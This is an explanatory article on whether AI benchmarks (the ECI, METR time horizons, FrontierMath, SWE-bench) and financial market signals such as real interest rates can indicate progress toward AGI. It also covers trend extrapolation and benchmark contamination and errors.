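# AI benchmarks and financial markets as indicators of progress toward AGI

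## What would count as evidence of progress toward AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody can directly observe how far away it is, so researchers, investors and governments rely on indicators. AI benchmarks and market prices are two kinds that are public and updated often. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to compare systems. The prices of bonds, shares and betting contracts are evidence of what traders expect.

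Benchmarks and financial markets currently seem to point in different directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems exhaust within months many benchmarks meant to last for years. Yet long-term real interest rates, the cost of borrowing after inflation, remain far below what standard theory predicts if investors were confident of explosive growth. Whether these facts conflict depends first on what "AGI" means, and then on what each indicator measures.

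### AGI and transformative AI

Whether AGI has already arrived depends on how it is defined. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, CEO of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes, and no empirical test is generally accepted. In February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) had already answered yes to the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, based on earlier systems. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who dates AGI to the first large language models, and Joscha Bach, an AGI pioneer, who thinks that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet.

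The disagreement is mostly about how to define AGI, not what the systems can do. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested one claim against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Definitions based on a full profile of mental abilities, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, did not support it, and economic definitions left it undecided without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so this is more an illustration than a result.

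Two definitions show how far apart the targets are. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, define AGI as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first one to already be superhuman on many of them. The Forecasting Research Institute sets a much higher bar in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its AGI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks.

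OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the operation of a computer. Astra looks close to meeting the DeepMind definition on these results, since the median person could solve few if any of the mathematics problems and "most tasks" allows for some weak spots. The results are much weaker evidence that Astra is close to meeting the Institute's definition. Mathematics is one occupation among hundreds, a system that fails more than a quarter of its computer tasks probably has some way to go before it beats strong professionals in every office job, and neither score includes a price.

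The mathematics result does not count as progress on one published AGI scale. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, so later results in mathematics cannot raise the total. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and retain it. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the score does not directly predict automation.

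Transformative AI is a different target from AGI because it is defined by its effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the term for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, whether or not it matches every human ability. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, turned this into two cases that economists can analyze: "aligned" AI, which pursues goals that match human values and raises the growth of world output above 30% a year, and "unaligned" AI, which causes human extinction. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years, compared with more than twenty at 3%.

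An AGI could exist for some time inside the company that built it without transforming anything. Sarma and colleagues, who used language models to draft their review for the research organisation RAND and then checked it, therefore distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is widely used and when its effects on society become measurable. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The delays are hard to predict from history. American manufacturing took two to four decades to show productivity gains from electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

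Survey forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In one survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to deployment and partly to framing. Framing probably explains much of it, since machines that outperform people at every task could do nearly all labour, and deploying them seems unlikely to take 69 years.

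### Level, speed and expectation

An indicator may measure what AI systems can do now, how fast that is changing, or what people expect. The scores from Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the first two. GPT-5's score of 57 is a level, and the rise from 27 to 57 in roughly two and a half years is a rate of change. A straight line through the two points would reach 100 around the start of 2029. Whether people take that projection seriously may depend on whether they expect memory, which scored zero both times, to improve as easily as mathematics did. Tests of AI systems don't measure such expectations. Surveys, forecasting platforms and market prices are attempts to measure them.

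Confusing the level of AI capability, the rate of progress and investors' expectations leads to bad inferences. Capability can be high while progress is slow, and systems that are improving quickly may still be far from AGI. A market price can accurately reflect a false belief. Expectations also depend partly on measured capability and progress, because investors read benchmark results. If share prices jump after a model gets a record score, the jump shows how investors interpreted the score and adds little evidence that the model is capable.

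### Yields, real rates and share prices

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower promises specified payments, but the bond's price changes from day to day. The yield is the annual return for someone who buys at today's price and holds the bond to the end, so yields fall when prices rise. If a government promises to pay $105 in a year, an investor who buys that promise for $100 earns 5%. If demand then pushes the price up to $102, the next buyer earns just under 3%. Traders measure changes in yield in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

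Part of an ordinary bond's yield only makes up for inflation. If a bond yields 5% and investors expect prices to rise by 3% a year, they expect their purchasing power to grow by about 2% a year, which is the real interest rate. Nobody can look up expected inflation, but Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) remove the need to estimate it. The US government raises their payments in line with consumer prices, so their yield is a real interest rate. Chow and colleagues prefer inflation-linked bonds for this reason, although only two or three decades of data exist for them. To widen the evidence, they also subtracted professional forecasters' expected inflation from ordinary yields, using surveys that cover 89 countries.

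Share prices are awkward evidence about AGI because the prospect of rapid growth could raise both expected profits, which would increase prices, and interest rates, which would lower them. A share is a claim on a company's future profits. In the simplest account, a profit of *D* dollars that arrives *t* years from now is worth *D*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today, where *r* is the annual return that investors demand, and the share price is the sum of these values. A profit of $100 twenty years away is worth about $67 today if *r* is 2%, but about $31 if *r* is 6%. If higher interest rates raised *r* from 2% to 6%, that profit would have to more than double to keep the same value today. Chow and colleagues conclude that the effect of transformative AI on share prices is ambiguous, especially because fear of extinction would lower them. They argue that real interest rates are a clearer signal because the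 prospect of either fast growth or extinction would raise them.

Betting contracts are easier to interpret. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and trades at 30 cents, the price implies a probability of about 30%.

All of these readings rely on the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can reliably beat the market by using it. The reasoning is that traders compete for profit. A fund manager with good grounds to think that real interest rates will jump would sell long-term bonds today, before they lose value. Enough such sales lower the price and raise the yield at once, and they continue until no easy gain is left. The hypothesis allows prices to turn out badly wrong, but it rules out errors that traders could have found in advance from available information and profited from. Chow and colleagues conclude that long-term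 real rates can help forecast transformative AI to the extent that markets aggregate information efficiently.

### Five tests of an indicator

An indicator of progress toward AGI needs the same properties that make a clinical thermometer trustworthy. It needs a known link to its target, like the expansion of the thermometer's liquid with heat, which physicists understand. Its readings must be comparable over time, just as 39°C means the same thing this year as it did last year. It must also resist gaming. A child can fake a fever by holding the bulb against a radiator, but a parent who watches can prevent that. The indicator must be sensitive in the range that matters, as a thermometer is across the few degrees in which fevers occur. Finally, it needs a record of past success, which thermometers have because doctors have compared their readings with patients' conditions for generations.

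A benchmark's link to AGI depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it claims to measure. ARC-AGI-3, for example, measures how efficiently an AI system works out what to do in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, cautions that a top score is not proof of AGI. Economic theory links real interest rates to AGI through how much people save when they expect to be far richer or dead.

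Two readings of the same indicator may not be comparable. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard harness, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and budget. With another harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%. A chart that mixed the two scores would appear to show a large gain in the model's ability when only the harness had changed. The ten-year TIPS yield is defined the same way every day, but government borrowing and central bank policy also affect it, so the same yield in two different years need not reflect the same beliefs about AI.

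Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Benchmarks are open to gaming because developers advertise benchmark scores, which gives them a reason to train for the test. Large bond markets are expensive to manipulate, but betting markets on distant questions often have few traders. Sarma and colleagues warn that a well-funded participant with a stake in AI companies could move prices in these betting markets to influence perceptions of AI progress.

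A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score near the maximum, and it can then no longer distinguish between them. Bonds are also limited as indicators, because a yield mainly reflects expectations for the years until the bond matures. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date of 2050 for the survey's demanding version of AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. If investors held the same view, it would barely affect ten-year yields, and one would have to look at thirty-year bonds.

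Every indicator of AGI has most trouble showing a track record. AGI on the more demanding definitions has not arrived, so there are no resolved forecasts of its arrival to check a method against, a gap that Sarma and colleagues count among the field's main weaknesses. The best available substitute is success in predicting a related outcome. Chow and colleagues compared real yields in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years, and found that higher yields tended to come before higher growth. They call this suggestive, because it is a correlation and the periods overlap. The data also come entirely from economies growing at ordinary rates, far below 30% a year.

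## How do benchmark scores become a trend and a date?

Most benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would score zero on FrontierMath, while recent systems would get nearly everything right on some tests from GPT-2's time. To compare GPT-2 with recent systems, forecasters need a measure that covers the whole range of ability.

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into a single number for each AI model. The research non-profit METR developed the time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of task it can complete, counted in the time a skilled human would need. To get a date from either measure, a forecaster plots the values for successive models, chooses a target level and extends the trend until it reaches that level.

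### One scale for many benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the ECI. Most AI models have been tested on only a few of the available benchmarks. The dataset held 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. But models with no benchmark in common can still be linked through other models. If models A and B have scores on one benchmark, and B and C have scores on another, B links A to C.

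A statistical model makes all of these links at once. It gives each AI model *m* a capability *C*ₘ and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*_b, and assumes that

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope *α*_b depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. The fitting program adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

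Only the difference between capability and difficulty affects the prediction, so the numbers have no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On an equally steep benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65, the same improvement would raise the score from 26% to 50%. A gain of ten percentage points can therefore reflect a lot of progress or very little, depending on how hard the benchmark is for the models being compared.

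Individual models' scores suggest that progress sped up. GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4 and scored 1.77, a gain of 0.17. Over the next 15 months, OpenAI's models gained another 0.88, with o1 scoring 2.28, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. Epoch AI continuously updates the index and publishes it on a different scale, on which it has scored GPT-4 at about 126, o1 at 142, GPT-5 at 150 and, in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Astra at 167.

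To measure how the pace changed, Ho and colleagues looked only at models that set a record when they came out. A single straight line fitted to these models rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A line with one bend fits best when the bend is in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. The second slope is 1.95 times the first, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for detecting an acceleration. They also tested the method on artificial data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The bend alone would be weak evidence, but METR's data show a similar change in 2024, so the acceleration is probably real even if its size and exact date are uncertain.

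A single number also hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. The number depends on the choice of benchmarks, too. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any new information about the models.

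The larger difficulty for forecasting is that nobody knows what a capability score of, say, 4.4 would look like in practice. Ho and colleagues suggest thinking in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", but admit that most people have only vague intuitions about how large that jump was. Measuring ability in hours is attractive because hours are easier to interpret.

### Measuring ability in working time

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started building the time horizon by timing people on tasks. The original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four files, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with the rules to be worked out from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making a tool for testing trading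 strategies run about thirty times faster takes eight hours.

METR recruited professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, who spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts at the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. METR had no usable timings for 21 tasks, so researchers estimated their lengths.

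The AI models then attempted each task about eight times, inside a harness that let them use tools. METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure, and fitted this curve separately for each model:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the human time for the task. The program fits *h* and *β* to the results. If *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate *p* as *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*), which for 80% is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

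With a *β* of 0.86, for example, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was usually four to six times shorter. The gap is wider for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Its 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, but its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, calculated from a noise-adjusted figure that METR reports.

The curve's shape is an assumption, and it can make a model's 50% horizon fall when its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it reaches 50% only at longer tasks. METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting Opus 4.6's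 results, and the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises another possibility, that an agent's success rate has a constant half-life, halving each time task length grows by a fixed amount. Every model's 80% horizon would then be 32% of its 50% horizon. The measured 80% horizons are a smaller share than that, which suggests that a constant half-life is too simple, although the failures on easy tasks probably exaggerate the difference.

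A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, not to how long a model can work alone. One of the original researchers corrected this common misreading in a January note for METR (2026). AI agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of similar length, so a model's success rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

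Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. A straight line on such a chart means a constant doubling time, which they estimated at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. They trust this slope more than any single horizon because the errors are shared across models. If METR happened to choose easy tasks, every model's horizon would be too long, but the growth rate would barely change.

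The ECI and the time horizon are closely related. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that had both measures to fit a conversion, and tested it on the rest. The ECI explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Converted to a time horizon, the ECI's bend in 2024 is a change from doubling every 6.4 months to every 3.3 months. Kwa and colleagues had identified a possible change from about seven months to four.

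Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an even closer match inside METR's own data. They estimated an ability score for each AI model in roughly the way that Ho and colleagues do, without assuming that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. After a simple rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, with an *R*² of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore track general ability on these tasks well, with values in hours that are less reliable than the shape of the curve.

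### From twelve hours to a working month

A doubling time and a starting point are enough to produce a date. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a revision of its measurements, with three doubling times that differ only in how far back the data go. The horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023, and every 88.6 days since 2024.

The calculation starts from Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours and ends at a working month, or 167 hours. That is 13.9 times longer, or about 3.8 doublings. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the number of days from February 2026 until the horizon reaches a month. The last column repeats the calculation for 80% success, where the model starts from about 70 minutes and needs 7.2 doublings.

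| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | 167 hours at 50% success | 167 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 337 days (January 2027) | 634 days (late 2027) |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 497 days (June 2027) | 937 days (September 2028) |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 747 days (early 2028) | 1,407 days (end of 2029) |

The 80% column assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 for the 50% horizon, so this seems reasonable.

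The forecaster's choices move the date by years. Fitting the trend from 2019 instead of 2024 adds more than a year at 50% success, and requiring 80% success adds between ten months and almost two years. The starting value matters much less. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were only six hours, the date would be one doubling later, a delay of 3 to 6.5 months.

It isn't obvious which row to believe. The 2024 acceleration appears in both the ECI and the time horizon, which is a good reason to give recent data more weight. But a trend that starts in 2024 is based on few models, and METR publishes a confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 (107 to 161 days) but not for the doubling time since 2024.

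The three doubling times also predate 3 March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in its fitting program. The program had penalized steep curves, which made the fitted curves too shallow and exaggerated the 50% horizons of recent models. METR reports that the fix lowered those horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 already includes the fix. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, so recalculated doubling times would probably be slightly longer and move the dates in the table by weeks.

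Published extrapolations usually come with an interval, which can be narrower than the real uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues originally extrapolated the long-term trend to a time horizon of one working month in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They warned that most of their uncertainty lay outside that interval, in possible changes to the trend and in whether the results apply to real work. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extrapolates METR's horizons with bands that account for which models happen to be in the sample but not for uncertainty about METR's tasks. It also follows a METR rule of omitting models with horizons above 16 hours. The omitted values are unreliable, but because they are all high, leaving them out could make recent growth look slower than it was.

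### Why a month?

Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours for two reasons, neither based on their data. First, new employees often start to be useful after about a month, so an AI system with a one-month horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as a new employee does. Second, they cite an essay by the researcher Richard Ngo, who defined a "1-month AGI" as a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who are given a month for the task. Ngo argued that such a system would beat people at founding companies, writing large applications and making new scientific discoveries.

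A one-month horizon on METR's tasks is a much weaker achievement than Ngo's 1-month AGI, as Kwa and colleagues point out. It covers only software and research tasks and requires success only half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in scientific questions, mathematics contests and software, doubling every two to six months. But METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A system could complete month-long programming tasks, still fail at short tasks in other occupations, and so not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI.

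The month of work, 167 hours, is also based on how long a task takes someone new to the project. When METR tested tasks from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the AI models performed about as the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio held for longer work, a task that takes a contractor 167 hours would take an experienced maintainer 9 to 33 hours.

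Other thresholds are just as defensible. *The Customer Is the Builder* uses a working day (8 hours), week (40), month (167) and year (2,000). Opus 4.6 has already passed the 8-hour threshold. Reaching a working year from 12 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or between 654 and 1,451 days at METR's three rates. One could also argue that AGI should have no limit on task length, since people can work on a project for decades. Kwa and colleagues note that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so that definition would give no date, however fast the doubling.

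The ability to complete a month-long task makes more sense as a warning sign of AGI than as a definition of it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that, once AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, governments revisit any plans that assume AGI is far away.

Getting a date from the ECI also requires a threshold, and there is no obvious one. Ho and colleagues extended the ECI trend to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which they translated into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30. Their conversion formula turns 4.4 into roughly 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of work around the clock or 48 weeks of 40 hours. The published figure is closer to the first, so it is probably in calendar weeks, and a reader who takes it as 17 working weeks would greatly underestimate the forecast time horizon.

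### Few tasks at the long end

Most of the extrapolation to a working month covers lengths at which METR has no tasks. Version 1.1 has 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more and none takes more than 30. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes about 3.8 doublings. The first 0.4 reaches 16 hours, the first 1.3 reaches 30, and the remaining 2.5, about two thirds of the total, are beyond the longest task.

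The long tasks that do exist have uncertain human completion times. METR has human timings for only 5 of the 31 and estimates for the others. By its own analysis, 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the highest estimates are more likely to have been overestimated, so the errors don't simply cancel out. METR made a rough correction for this, which lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes, but stressed that the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to a 60% reduction.

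A handful of tasks can also change the estimated horizon substantially. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon drops by nearly five hours, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop comes from about five machine-learning problems on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

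Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the tasks and also the professionals METR timed, whom it calls "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". This criticism applies more to the horizon lengths than to their trend. If METR's professionals were all twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The bias would distort the trend only if it differed between short and long tasks. This is possible, since METR timed people on most short tasks but estimated the times for most long ones.

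The most serious problem for the extrapolation is that equal multiples of human time may not mean equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model therefore needed much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Their version of the curve outperformed the standard one on all 12 of their measures at predicting results on tasks not used to fit it, though much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

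They don't dispute the exponential growth so far, but they see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the same line. If difficulty levels off again there, perhaps because a month-long project is mostly a series of day-long ones, models could reach 167 hours sooner than the table suggests. It could take much longer if long projects need something short ones don't, such as remembering what went wrong three weeks ago.

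### Revised tasks and undisclosed compute

Fitting a trend over several years also assumes that the measure stays the same. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. It also moved to different testing software, which had a much smaller effect than the task changes. The estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. These revisions shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and almost none of that change came from new AI models. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but says it has slightly changed the quantity it is estimating.

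In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined this revision as part of a wider audit of public evidence up to August 2026. For seven AI models that METR had measured with both versions, he fitted a line relating the logarithm of the new horizon to that of the old. The slope would be 1 if the revision had changed every horizon by the same percentage. It was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. For the period since 2024, the old version gave a doubling time of 109 days. Dividing that by 1.206 gives 90 days, close to the 89 that METR now reports, so the change of tasks can explain nearly all of the apparent speed-up between the two versions.

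The audit is a single-author preprint based on only seven models. Costa calculates that it would take about 31 models in common to reliably detect a slope that differed from 1 by 10%. His method also assumes the old horizons are exact, but errors in them would tend to make the estimated slope too low. The audit still gives forecasters a reason not to join old and new horizons into one line without an adjustment. METR's own 196.5-day figure joins them, because it takes the values for models before 2023 from the older version.

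Costa also asked whether forecasts could use training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model, instead of the date. Extrapolating a trend over time assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same rate. Compute is one of the main drivers, and its growth depends on budgets and chip supplies, which could change. A forecast based on compute could account for such changes, but it would need models whose compute and time horizon are both public, and Costa's sample of 62 AI systems included only seven.

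All 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had training compute estimates, but METR had measured none of them. METR had measured 26 of the 27 closed models, but 19 of the 27 had no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. Costa chose the sample himself and doesn't present it as a census, so the exact proportions mean little. But adding more models of the same kind wouldn't fill these gaps, because the companies with the most capable systems have mostly stopped publishing their training compute.

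The effect of a slowdown in compute growth depends on how much progress relies on compute, and estimates of that are very loose. Using three families of Meta's open LLaMA models, Ho and colleagues estimated that if compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the overall trend. By their conversion, the time horizon would then double about every seven and a half months instead of every four. Their estimates for algorithms range from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so a halt in compute growth could leave the trend almost unchanged or slow it to about a fifth of its pace.

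## When does a benchmark score misstate what a model can do?

The ECI and the time horizon both depend on results from individual tasks. If those results are wrong, careful curve-fitting won't repair them.

People usually use a benchmark score to estimate how often a model would succeed on similar tasks it has never seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together justify this inference. The test data must be independent of the model, the tasks must be a random sample of that kind of task, and there must be enough of them for chance variation to average out. AI benchmarks often fail all three. Developers train models on much of the public internet, benchmark designers pick tasks because they are hard, and FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, has only 43 problems.

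A score also depends on how the test is run. Costa writes it as

*Y* = *h*(*θ*; *p*, *r*, *j*) + *ε*,

where *θ* is the model's ability, *p* the prompts and harness, *r* the computing budget, *j* the judge that marks the answers, and *ε* noise. The function *h* is different for each benchmark and each version of it. Any of these can change *Y* while *θ* stays the same.

### Contamination

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 public Python projects. The model gets a report of a real bug or missing feature and the code from before programmers addressed it. It has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers check each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

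The reports and the original fixes are all online, so they easily end up in training data. A model that has memorized a fix can repeat it, which makes its score too high. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to get them to recall it. All three reproduced some of the fixes or task descriptions word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks.

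This proves exposure, but not how many points it added. The best clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which wasn't explicitly specified in the task description. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 referred to a later version of the project that had added such a parameter. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the record had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Some of the solutions may have been lucky guesses, but memorization may also have helped with easier tasks, where nobody would notice.

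The usual remedy is to keep the tasks secret. FrontierMath's problems are mostly unpublished, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has 28, with solutions, of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the 28, they should do better on those than on the 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 18% and 50% for GPT-5.2 Pro. On the easier Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences is statistically significant. The comparison is good evidence against wholesale memorization, but with so few problems it would probably miss a small effect.

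### Faulty tasks

Secrecy also means that few people can check the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the version released in June, after human review, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, the errors affected 19 of the 50 problems.

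An error in a problem or its answer key usually makes scores too low, because the grader rejects correct answers. On one public problem, several models correctly answered the question as written, but its author had intended a different question. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores are higher on the corrected benchmark, while the ranking of the models is similar.

The errors also misled people about what models couldn't do. Before the correction, Epoch AI had run many models on FrontierMath repeatedly and estimated that less than 70% of it was within their reach. Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved, which suggested that the models were near their limit. But 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 later needed correction or removal, leaving 57% that were sound. Errors in the test probably explain at least part of the apparent limit.

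SWE-bench Verified had the same problem. OpenAI's engineers audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't mention, such as the exact name of a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, which would include any impossible ones. The faulty tasks number 82, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the record was already 80.9%.

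OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks out of 731, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, less than five months after making it.

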